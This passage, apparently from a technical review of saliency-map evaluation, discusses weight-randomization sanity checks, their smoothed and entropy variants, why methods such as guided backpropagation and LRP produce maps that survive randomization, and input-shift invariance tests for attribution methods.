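|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | The order of the pixels | Pixels at zero in both maps, if the analyst removes the signs |
| Pearson correlation | Differences from each map's mean | A few extreme pixels that the maps share |
| SSIM | Means, variances and covariance in small patches | Patches that are nearly flat in both maps |
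| HOG correlation | The directions of edges | Outlines that come from the image |
| Cosine similarity | The proportions of the scores | A large positive mean |
| Overlap of the top tenth | Which pixels score highest | A bright area that every map has, such as the centre |

The overlap of the brightest 10% of pixels is a suitable measure for a map that people will glance at to find the important region, because they will mostly notice the bright parts. It leaves out the other 90% of the map, so it's best to pair it with a rank correlation. The overlap expected by chance depends on whether the intersection is divided by one map's highlighted area or by the combined area of both. For two unrelated maps, it is about 10% of the former but only about 5% of the latter.

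### Scores for unrelated maps

To interpret a similarity score, an analyst needs to know what score unrelated maps would get. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by comparing maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. For the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the average rank correlations, SSIM and HOG correlation were all within 0.005 of zero. Scores for pairs of pure noise maps were just as close to zero, except for a HOG correlation of 0.078 when both maps contained uniformly distributed noise.

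So a score of 0.5 in the 2018 tests was higher than the formula would give for two maps of pure noise. But noise is an unrealistic comparison for most saliency maps, which have smooth regions and often highlight the centre of the picture, so two of them can be fairly similar without depending on the same weights. Sundararajan and Taly's figure of 0.424 is a better reference point for integrated gradients on MNIST, because it includes the similarity that comes from the picture. An analyst who used zero instead would mistake that similarity for insensitivity to the weights.

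### Why noisy maps score well

The calibration also confirms that a method returning fresh noise for every network would get a similarity score near zero, the best possible result. Binder and colleagues prove a general version of this for SSIM. Their Theorem 1 fixes the means of the two patches and assumes that the covariance isn't negative. The absolute value of the SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and it is at most

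$$\frac{C_2}{C_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

The covariance appears only in the numerator of the second factor, so setting it to zero makes that factor as small as possible. The first factor can't exceed 1 in absolute value because $2|m_Am_B|$ is never greater than $m_A^2+m_B^2$. With variances of 0.04, this gives the 0.011 from the earlier example.

They prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference. If the covariance between the ranks can't be negative, the lowest possible Spearman correlation is zero. With their scaling, the mean squared difference is largest when the covariance is zero, and it equals 2 if either map also has a mean of zero. The supplement also states that the covariance of the ranks is non-negative exactly when the covariance of the scores is. The six-pixel maps above show that this isn't true in general, but the theorem about the ranks doesn't depend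 on it.

Binder and colleagues think that this explains part of the gradient's success in the 2018 tests. In deep ReLU networks the gradient resembles noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. For both the gradient and integrated gradients, they found a mean squared difference close to 2 between the maps before and after randomization, and they took this as a possible sign of noise. However, a noiseless map that changed completely would also give a value near 2. The theorem shows only that noise could produce the gradient's good scores.

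Suppose a method returns the same edge picture for every network, plus independent noise with four times the picture's variance. The correlation between the maps before and after randomization would be $1/(1+4)=0.2$. An analyst would probably count this as a clear pass, although the method doesn't use the weights at all.

If the maps from the trained and randomized networks have a correlation of 0.2, the analyst can check whether the change in weights explains the low value. This involves making two copies of the image with a little noise added to each, computing a map for each copy with the trained network, and comparing the two maps. If their correlation is also 0.2, randomizing the weights made no more difference than the noise did. If it is 0.9, the drop to 0.2 comes from the weights. The check needs only two extra maps per image and works with any similarity score.

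### Averaging over noisy inputs

Hedström and colleagues propose removing the noise before comparing the maps. Their smoothed test, which they call Smooth MPRT, makes $N$ noisy copies of the image, averages the maps for those copies, and does the same with the randomized network. If $s$ is the similarity score and each $\eta_i$ is Gaussian noise, the result is

$$s\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x+\eta_i;w),\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x+\eta_i;w')\right).$$

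They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies. The results changed a lot up to 50 copies and only slightly after that, so they recommend 50. In the model with the edge picture, averaging 50 independent noise terms would reduce the noise variance from 4 times the picture's variance to 0.08 times. The correlation between the two maps would then rise from 0.2 to 0.93, showing that the part of the map without noise does not change with the weights. If that part did change, averaging would not make the two maps similar.

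The main text and the supplement describe the noise differently. The main text refers to the usual SmoothGrad convention, in which the noise level is the standard deviation divided by the range of the pixel values, so a level of 0.2 means a standard deviation of 0.2 times the range. The supplement gives the standard deviation as 0.2 divided by the range. Anyone repeating the test should check the code.

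Hedström and colleagues used the smoothed test with SSIM and bottom-up randomization on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The gradient-based maps were much more similar to their originals than in the ordinary test, as we would expect if these methods had benefited from noise. The similarity scores for guided backpropagation and a form of LRP barely changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

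A method that returns only random numbers still scores well on the smoothed test. The average of 50 unrelated noise maps is also noise, so its correlation with another such average is close to zero. Smoothing doesn't help here because the maps have no fixed picture underneath the noise for it to expose. Comparing two averages from the same trained network would reveal the problem, because they would also be uncorrelated.

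Hedström and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. For a network with 16 layers, the test requires 850 maps per image instead of 17. SmoothGrad already averages over noisy inputs, so smoothing makes the plain gradient harder to distinguish from SmoothGrad. The noise may also be a real property of the method. Someone who uses the plain gradient will see the noisy map, and the test result for a smoothed map may not apply to it.

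### Comparing entropy instead of the maps

Their other proposal, Efficient MPRT, replaces the similarity score altogether. It measures how evenly a map's scores are spread over a histogram, before and after randomizing the whole network. The analyst divides the scores into $B$ bins and finds the share $p_i$ in each one. The entropy of the map is

$$\xi=-\sum_{i=1}^B p_i\log p_i,$$

and the result of the test is the relative increase,

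$$\frac{\xi_{\text{after}}-\xi_{\text{before}}}{\xi_{\text{before}}}.$$

With four bins containing 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the scores, the entropy is 0.94. If randomization spreads the scores evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the result is 0.47. A result of zero means the entropy stayed the same, and a negative result means it fell. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins, a number they chose by experiment because the standard rules gave inconsistent results.

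The reasoning is that a random network spreads its class probabilities more evenly, so a faithful map should also become less informative. The connection is loose, because the entropy of the class probabilities measures the network's uncertainty about the class, while the entropy of the map depends on how many pixels have high or low scores. Still, the test gives a map of random numbers a score close to zero instead of a perfect one, because the map's histogram is almost even before randomization and stays that way.

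Hedström and colleagues checked this by including random maps alongside ten attribution methods. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and a small convolutional network, LeNet, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The random maps consistently ranked lower in the entropy test than in the original one, though Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a form of LRP sometimes did slightly worse than the random maps.

The ranking of the real methods also changed considerably. Guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every task, and none reached the highest possible entropy after randomization. The change in ranking doesn't show which test is right, and the entropy test favors methods whose original maps have most scores in a few bins, because their highest possible result is larger. A method that starts with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its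 scores in four bins can reach 0.47, but one that starts with 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% can't exceed 0.04.

The entropy also ignores where in the image each score lies. If randomization moved the bright region from the bird to the sky without changing the scores, the histogram would be the same and the result would be zero. The analyst might then wrongly conclude that the map didn't depend on the weights. Conversely, if the scores of a positive map were all squared, every pixel would keep its rank and the map would highlight the same places, but the entropy would usually change. The test is therefore better used alongside a comparison of the two maps than in place of one.

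### How reliable the repaired tests are

Hedström and colleagues measured the tests' reliability using the approach from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They disturbed the images or the weights slightly and checked whether a test's scores and its ranking of the methods stayed about the same. They then disturbed the images or the weights severely and checked whether the scores changed and the rankings fell. They combined the results into a reliability score between 0 and 1.

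They measured each test's reliability on the four tasks with four groups of attribution methods, for 16 combinations. The entropy test was the most reliable in nine and the smoothed test in seven. The original test was never the most reliable, but it was more reliable than one of the two repaired tests in eight combinations, and many of the differences were small. For example, on VGG-16 with the group containing the gradient's magnitude, a form of LRP, and gradient times input, the entropy test scored 0.651, the smoothed test 0.649, and the original test 0.650, with standard deviations of about 0.05.

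Averaging the scores separately for the small and large networks shows where the improvement comes from.

| Test | LeNet on MNIST and Fashion MNIST | VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.668 | 0.625 |
| Smoothed | 0.614 | 0.635 |
| Original | 0.600 | 0.623 |

On ImageNet, the entropy test was practically no more reliable than the original, and the smoothed test was ahead by only 0.012. Most of the entropy test's advantage came from small networks and simple images.

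A test can also be reliable in this sense and still measure the wrong thing. Shuffling the pixels of every map would not change the entropy test's result, so its reliability score would be the same even if the maps no longer showed where the attributions were.

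## Finding out why a map survives randomization

When a map barely changes under random weights, the attribution method's formula often explains why. Some methods multiply their scores by the image, so its outline appears in the map whatever the weights are. Convolution can make edges stand out even when the filters are random. Other methods discard negative signals on the way back through the network, which can leave the later layers with almost no influence on the map. A few extra maps are usually enough to identify the cause, which determines what the original map can still be used for.

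### Multiplying by the image

For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with random weights, gradient times input gives pixel $i$ the score $w_ix_i$, which is noise scaled by the pixel's brightness. Integrated gradients gives $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, which is the same if the baseline is black. Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly print half this value in their 2018 paper, which would make the scores add up to only half of $f(x)-f(\bar x)$.

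Like Sundararajan and Taly, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by two unrelated random vectors. They found that the image's structure dominated the random numbers, especially in sparse images such as MNIST digits.

A short calculation shows why sparse images are worse. Suppose the random weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the pixel values have mean $m$ and variance $v$. If the analyst takes absolute values, the Pearson correlation between the two products is

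$$\frac{2v}{\pi(m^2+v)-2m^2}.$$

This value is 0.58 for an image that is 80% black and 20% white. It is 0.26 for a photograph with a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and zero for a plain grey square. If the analyst keeps the signs, the value is zero for every image.

These figures understate how alike the two maps look, because people see small areas rather than single pixels. For an image made of large black and white areas of equal size, the correlation between the two maps is 0.47 pixel by pixel, but about 0.96 after averaging each map over blocks of 25 pixels, which removes most of the noise and leaves the image. This may be why the junco's outline was still so easy to see in the 2018 maps.

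### Edges from a random filter

The plain gradient doesn't multiply by the image, but it can still show edges. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that applies one 3×3 filter $w$ to a grey image, passes the responses through a ReLU and adds them up (sum pooling):

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\max\bigl(0,(w*x)_{ij}\bigr).$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. A pixel away from the border contributes to nine responses, and only the positive ones affect the output. Its gradient is therefore

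$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}.$$

In this formula, the gradient at a pixel depends on the image only through the nine on-off values around that pixel. In an evenly lit area these are all 1 or all 0, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are 1 and some are 0, so the gradient is different.

For example, suppose the brightness $x_i$ jumps from 1 to 4 in the middle of a single long row of pixels, and the filter's response at pixel $i$ is $x_{i+1}+x_i-3x_{i-1}$.

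| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Filter response | −1 | −1 | 2 | 5 | −4 | −4 |
| Gradient | 0 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient is zero everywhere except around the jump. It is also zero in evenly lit areas under any filter whose weights have a negative sum. About half of all random filters have such weights.

The map still depends on the filter. The mirror image of this filter has no positive response anywhere in the row, so its gradient is zero even at the jump. A filter with only positive weights responds everywhere, so its map is constant and shows no edges. Random filters can therefore change the signs and sizes of the scores, while the image still determines where the scores vary.

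Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with several convolutional layers. However, sum pooling gives every response an output weight of 1, so no negative signals reach the ReLU during the backward pass, and guided backpropagation would return the same map as the gradient. If the output weights varied randomly by position, the gradient would vary even across an evenly lit area, and noise could hide the edges. Guided backpropagation behaves differently in such a network.

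### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet partly reconstruct the input. DeconvNet is an older method that also sets negative signals to zero in the backward pass but ignores which ReLUs were active in the forward pass.

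"A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations" first analyzes a network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Theorem 1 states that if $N$ is large enough, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained.

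To see why, consider a filter $w$ at an image patch $y$, with output weight $V$. Guided backpropagation sends $w$ back to the patch only if the unit is active, meaning $w\cdot y>0$, and multiplies it by $\max(0,V)$. Active filters point in many directions, but all of them lean towards the patch. When we average over them, the parts at right angles to the patch cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb E\bigl[w\,\mathbf 1(w\cdot y>0)\bigr]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},\qquad \mathbb E\bigl[\max(0,V)\bigr]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

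So each patch gets back a scaled copy of itself, and together the copies form the image. With the ordinary gradient, $V$ keeps its sign and averages to zero, so the copies cancel and only noise remains. Without max pooling, DeconvNet also gives noise, because it includes the inactive filters and the average of all the filters is zero. With max pooling, DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation, because pooling keeps the largest response in each small area, which usually comes from an active unit.

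The last step of the proof assumes that all patches have the same length $\lVert y\rVert$. If they don't, dividing by $\lVert y\rVert$ evens out differences in brightness between areas. If the brightness along a row of pixels jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and the filters are three pixels wide, the scores around the jump are 1.73, 1.39, 0.99, 2.22, 1.85 and 1.73. The dark and bright areas both get 1.73, so only the jump stands out. This may help explain why maps from guided backpropagation look so much like the output of an edge detector.

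Nie and colleagues tested the theory on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network with 256 filters of 7×7 pixels, the cat was visible in the guided backpropagation map, while the gradient and DeconvNet gave noise. Adding max pooling made the cat visible in the DeconvNet map too. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods gave noise. On a smaller copy of the photograph, 70,000 hidden units still recovered the cat less well than 64 convolutional filters. This fits the theory, because the number of filters needed to recover the image grows with the size of the patch, and a fully connected unit's patch is the whole image.

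They also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images, using VGG-16 with trained and with random weights. With both sets of weights, the two classes' maps differed from each other much more for gradients than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet.

In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two hardly did. This is weaker evidence, because the gradient is noisy and might have changed after any small alteration. Adding random noise of the same size that leaves the predicted class unchanged would control for this.

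The theorem covers only random weights, and the argument for trained networks is less convincing. Nie and colleagues point out that two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have weights with nearly identical histograms. They infer that the map is almost the same whichever of these units it starts from, and therefore for every class. But weights with identical histograms can have opposite effects, as $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ do. The comparison of classes on 10,000 images supports the conclusion much better.

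### Why later layers can lose their influence

Many forms of LRP also produce maps that hardly depend on the class, but for a different reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, trace this to a rule that passes relevance back only through positive contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{\max(0,x_iw_{ij})}{\sum_{i'}\max(0,x_{i'}w_{i'j})}\,R_j.$$

It is known as the $z^+$ rule, or as LRP with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. For a given image, the fractions are fixed, so passing relevance back through a layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries.

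Suppose every layer has the matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and that two classes start from the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. (The rule would also scale each column to add up to 1, which makes little difference here.)

| Layers passed | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.949 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | 0.9989 |
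| 3 | (13, 8) | (8, 5) | 0.99998 |

The angle between the two maps falls from 90 degrees to 18, then 2.7, then 0.4. After rescaling, the final maps are too similar to tell which class each one explains.

This happens because multiplying a vector by a non-negative matrix adds up the matrix's columns in various amounts, without subtracting any. The result lies between the columns, and each further layer narrows the range of directions. If we change one sign, so that the rows are $(2,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, the cosine similarities are −0.32, −0.71 and −0.80, and after six layers the two maps are at right angles again.

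Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-1 matrix has the form $c\gamma^\top$, so multiplying it by any starting vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^\top v)\,c$. The starting vector therefore affects only the size and sign of the map.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so the theorem doesn't show how close it gets to rank 1. In a simulation with random positive matrices of roughly the sizes in VGG-16, seven multiplications were enough to make all the columns point in the same direction, to within rounding error. Convolutional layers converge more slowly across an image, because each filter mixes only neighbouring positions.

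The layers near the input still affect the map. In the example, class 1 has the map $(13,8)$. Replacing the matrix nearest the output with one whose rows are $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$ gives $(14,9)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the original. Putting the same new matrix nearest the input instead gives $(11,18)$, and the second pixel now scores higher than the first. A top-down test of such a method would show almost no change until it reached the early layers.

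### Which methods the problem affects

Sixt and colleagues measure convergence without changing any weights. They replace the relevance at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers in turn, pass each set back through the network, and record the cosine similarity between the two results at each layer. If the layers have merged all directions into one, the similarity is 1 or -1. They used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network.

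| Method | Do the maps lose the later layers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with $\alpha=1,\beta=0$; deep Taylor decomposition; excitation backpropagation | Yes | Non-negative matrices |
| LRP with $\alpha=2,\beta=1$ | Yes, in the measurements | Positive contributions still dominate |
| LRP with $\alpha=5,\beta=4$ | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 | More negative entries, but noisier maps |
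| PatternNet and PatternAttribution | Yes, in the measurements | The matrices share a dominant direction |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Yes | A ReLU or threshold on the backward signal |
| Basic LRP rule, gradient times input | No | Ordinary gradient, with its signs |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative relevance mix |

RectGrad passes a signal back only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference input. It keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the mixing had prevented convergence. They argue that integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and SHAP can't have this problem either, because those methods use the ordinary gradient or treat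 the network as a black box.

The name LRP therefore covers methods whose maps survive randomization for different reasons. Wang and colleagues note that one common form is equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor, so the outline in its maps comes from the image. When LRP propagates only positive contributions, the later layers also lose their influence on the map. Sarpong and Commey list modified backward rules as a source of failed randomization tests, but DeepLIFT uses a modified rule and doesn't fail for this reason.

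Two other tests gave the same grouping. When Sixt and colleagues compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, the SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. The converging methods' maps also stayed similar when they randomized the weights from the top layer down, even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers.

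The cosine measure can miss differences in where maps are bright, because in convolutional layers it compares the channels at each position separately. If one map is bright on a cat and another on a dog, but the channels at each position keep the same proportions, the similarity is 1 everywhere. This limitation matters for a common repair, which uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and a rule favouring positive contributions in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the repaired maps changed under randomization, but mostly because whole areas became brighter or darker, while the detail within each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the repair didn't solve the problem.

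Another repair, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the example, scaling $(13,8)$ and $(8,5)$ to each sum to 1 and then subtracting leaves about $(0.004,-0.004)$. Rescaled to full brightness, this would look like strong evidence for and against the class. The map now depends on the class, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the underlying convergence remains.

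### One explanation for both groups?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, object that the theory of image recovery covers guided backpropagation but not LRP, and that the reverse is true of the theory of non-negative matrices. They propose that both kinds of method filter out negative terms, which makes the map align more closely with the input.

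In the small network with two hidden units, for example, the gradient, $(-1,2)$, is perpendicular to the input, $(2,1)$, while the guided backpropagation map, $(1,1)$, has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the input.

Zheng and colleagues prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, any such method approximately returns the input. They assume only that the weights have zero mean and no preferred direction, which is weaker than assuming a normal distribution. But the result seems too strong for the $z^+$ rule. If we ignore the rule's scaling, as they do, and assume normally distributed weights, the average score of pixel $i$ before any multiplication by the image is proportional to $1+x_i/\lVert x\rVert$. In a patch of 27 equal values, the second term is only 0.19, so the result is mostly a constant plus a faint copy of the image. LRP then multiplies by the image,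 which probably accounts for most of the resemblance to the input.

They also conclude, more favourably, that these maps represent the input information the model uses in its decision. The theorem can't establish this, because a random network returns the image without having learned to use any of it.

### Guided backpropagation maps that did change

Any explanation must also account for the cases where guided backpropagation maps changed, such as Yona and Greenfeld's images with two objects. A possible reason, offered by Nie and colleagues, is that training makes the filters respond to particular patterns, so a patch that matches none of them activates no units and disappears from the map. The map is then a partial copy of the image, and the convolutional layers determine which parts are missing.

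They tested this on VGG-16 by loading the trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the rest random. As the number of trained convolutional layers grew, more of the background disappeared. Once those layers were loaded, using trained or random weights in the fully connected layers made almost no difference. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, while randomizing only a late one left it clean. These results come from looking at a few pictures, without similarity scores, but they agree with the 2020 finding that the maps don't depend on the weights of the higher layers.

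Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the 2018 paper's code that kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the randomization reached the early layers. So the paper's claim that these maps never changed was too strong for those layers. If the bone-age comparison used the same code, the bug may have affected it too, because every layer of that network was random, including the early ones.

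Yona and Greenfeld's networks learned different tasks, so they could have developed different early filters. The results are consistent with a method that depends on early layers and ignores late ones, but they don't prove that it does. A more direct test would be to train one set of lower layers, freeze it, and add two sets of upper layers, one to name the digit and one to name the shape. If the guided backpropagation maps still differed clearly, the upper layers would have to be responsible.

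### A diagnostic sequence

The checks below start with the one that changes least. They need only a few maps per image, and each map should go through the same preparation as in the original test.

1. **Change the class.** Keep the image and the trained weights, and compute the map for a different class. A photograph with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, is best, because the two classes should then depend on different areas. In an image with one object, similar maps may be correct. Hiding patches and recording both class scores will show whether the classes really depend on different areas. If they do but the maps are the same, the method is losing the information that separates the classes. Because no weights change, features that survive top-down randomization can't be the reason.

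2. **Randomize only the late layers.** Use several random draws and check that the network's response to hidden patches has changed. Then restore those layers and randomize only the first one. If the map changes only in the second case, it depends on early features but not on how the network combines them into a class. For LRP and similar methods, the cosine measure can show at which layer the dependence disappears. The analyst should also look for reversed signs. With the $z^+$ rule, a random output layer can turn a positive class score negative, which flips the whole map and gives a correlation of −1 although the picture is the same.

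3. **Remove the input factor.** For gradient times input this leaves the gradient, and for integrated gradients the average gradient along the path. It is better to leave out the multiplication than to divide the finished map by the image, because division fails on black pixels. If the outline fades, it came from the image. If the map has no input factor, or the outline remains without it, the cause is elsewhere.

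4. **Compare with an edge detector.** Let $r_{TR}$ be the correlation between the trained and random maps, and $r_{TE}$ and $r_{RE}$ their correlations with the edge picture. The correlation that remains after accounting for the edges is
$$\frac{r_{TR}-r_{TE}\,r_{RE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TE}^2)(1-r_{RE}^2)}}.$$
With $r_{TR}=0.6$, $r_{TE}=0.8$ and $r_{RE}=0.75$, this is zero, so the edges can account for all of the similarity. If the maps had correlations of only 0.3 with the edge picture, it would be 0.56, and something else would have to explain most of it.

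For the last check, it also helps to compute the map for an image reduced to its edges. Adebayo and colleagues did this and found that the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as for the full image. A classifier may rely on edges, so a map's resemblance to an edge picture isn't a fault in itself. It counts against the method when the random network's map resembles the edge picture just as closely.

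| Cause | Different class | Random late layers | Without the input factor | Edge picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by the image | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays | Outline fades | Bright areas stand out as well as edges |
| Convolution with random filters | Scores change, edges may stay | Scores change, edges may stay | No difference | Similar before and after |
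| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Almost no change | Nothing to remove | Similar, with some background missing after training |
| Non-negative matrices | Same map, perhaps with reversed signs | Same map, perhaps with reversed signs | Still the same for every class | Depends on the early layers |

A method can have more than one of these problems. LRP with only positive contributions loses information from the later layers and also multiplies by the image, so removing the input factor won't make its maps depend on the class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a coarse, class-dependent map by a detailed map that hardly depends on the class. If the bright region moves from a cat to a dog when the class changes, the move may be informative, but the whiskers and fur inside that region are not evidence of what the classifier used.

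## Testing changes that should leave the map the same

A program could use a network's weights as the seed for a random number generator and return the resulting noise as a saliency map. New weights would produce new noise, so the program would pass every weight randomization test, since two unrelated noise maps have nearly the lowest possible SSIM. It would also pass the check that compares maps for two noisy copies of an image, because both copies use the same weights. To expose the program, an analyst needs an invariance test, which changes something that should not affect the explanation and checks that the map stays the same.

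Invariance tests alone are just as easy to pass, because an edge detector's output stays the same however the model's weights change. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) lists sensitivity to the weights and similar explanations for similar inputs among the necessary conditions for a faithful explanation.

### Shifting the input

A program can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. This choice shouldn't affect which parts of a picture a classifier relied on. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this idea into a test. They add a constant vector $m$ to every input and subtract $w\cdot m$ from the bias of each first-layer unit, where $w$ is the unit's weights. The signal entering the unit's ReLU is then

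$$w\cdot(x+m)+b-w\cdot m=w\cdot x+b,$$

so every activation and output is the same as before.

For example, a linear model with weights $(2,-1)$ and no bias outputs 5 for the input $(3,1)$. If we add $(10,10)$ to the input, we have to set the bias to −10 to keep the output at 5.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $(3,1)$ | $(13,11)$ |
| Output | $6-1=5$ | $26-11-10=5$ |
| Gradient | $(2,-1)$ | $(2,-1)$ |
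| Gradient times input | $(6,-1)$ | $(26,-11)$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $(0,0)$ | $(6,-1)$ | $(26,-11)$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted to $(10,10)$ | – | $(6,-1)$ |

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST with a network of three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. One copy took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%. The maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet and PatternAttribution were identical for the two copies. The maps from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline changed. SmoothGrad changed whenever the method it averaged did. White pixels have the value 0 in the second copy, so its gradient times input map is blank on the white strokes of the digit and can be bright on the background.

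Kindermans and colleagues also showed how to choose $m$ so that gradient times input returns any map $\hat s$ one likes:

$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\partial S/\partial x}-x.$$

We can give both features of the linear model a score of 1 by shifting the input by $(-2.5,-2)$ to $(0.5,-1)$ and setting the bias to 3. The output is still 5. Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift in the same way to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for an image of a digit, limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients. It didn't appear in the PatternAttribution map, because that method uses covariances in the data, and adding a constant doesn't change them.

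PatternAttribution and guided backpropagation both do well on tests of changes that should leave the map the same, even though Sixt and colleagues found that a network's later layers have almost no influence on the maps these methods produce.

### What counts as absence

A simple defense of integrated gradients is to shift the baseline along with the input. The difference $x-\bar x$ and the gradients along the path then stay the same, so the map can't change. The last row of the table shows this.

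With the baseline left at $(0,0)$, the scores $(26,-11)$ add up to 15. This is also correct, because the shifted model's output is 5 at the input and −10 at $(0,0)$. But $(0,0)$ now corresponds to $(-10,-10)$ in the original encoding, so the scores compare the input with a different baseline. On MNIST, an all-zero image is black in one encoding and white in the other, and comparing an input with a black image need not give the same map as comparing it with a white one.

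The dispute is therefore about which input represents the absence of a signal. Kindermans and colleagues object that integrated gradients leaves this choice to the user. A uniform image of the darkest pixel value worked as a baseline when they shifted every pixel by the same amount, but failed when the shift $m$ was a checkerboard pattern. After that shift, an image with no digit is the checkerboard itself. A user who knows $m$ can correct the baseline, but one who has only the trained network and its data may not know that the baseline needs correcting.

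Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero. This would catch the mistake in the linear example, where the shifted model gives −10 at $(0,0)$ and 0 at $(10,10)$. But it isn't enough by itself, because the output is also 0 at $(5,0)$, and that baseline gives the map $(16,-11)$. Sundararajan and colleagues also say that the baseline should contain no signal, and suggest a black image for object recognition.

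Even a black image can be a poor baseline. Trapped air looks dark on a chest radiograph, so a black baseline tends to give low scores to the pixels that show a pneumothorax. Choosing a baseline therefore takes knowledge of the images. Running the shift test with a corrected baseline is a good check of the software, because integrated gradients must then return the same map up to rounding error.

### Two networks with the same function

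The original and shifted models agree only when each receives its own version of the input. Given the same input, $(3,1)$, one returns 5 and the other −5. Implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with the same function should get identical maps, therefore doesn't apply to them. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed the axiom, argue that a network often has more parameters than its function requires, so training may arrive at either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on where it started. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that if two networks with the same function get different maps, the scores may carry information about the architecture.

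Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights is one case of a general rule. For any positive number $c$,

$$v\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)=\frac{v}{c}\max(0,\,c\,w\cdot x+c\,b).$$

In the small network with two hidden units, the first unit has incoming weights $(1,1)$ and an output weight of 1. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c=10$ and dividing the output weight by $c$ gives $(10,10)$ and 0.1. The unit's activation for the input $(2,1)$ rises from 3 to 30, but it still contributes 3 to the output. The gradient stays at $(-1,2)$ because the unit still contributes $0.1\times(10,10)=(1,1)$ to it.

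This test needs only one extra map per image. The noise program would fail it, and so would the method that adds up first-layer activations. But guided backpropagation and the basic LRP rule pass it, because the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel in both.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that is harder on LRP:

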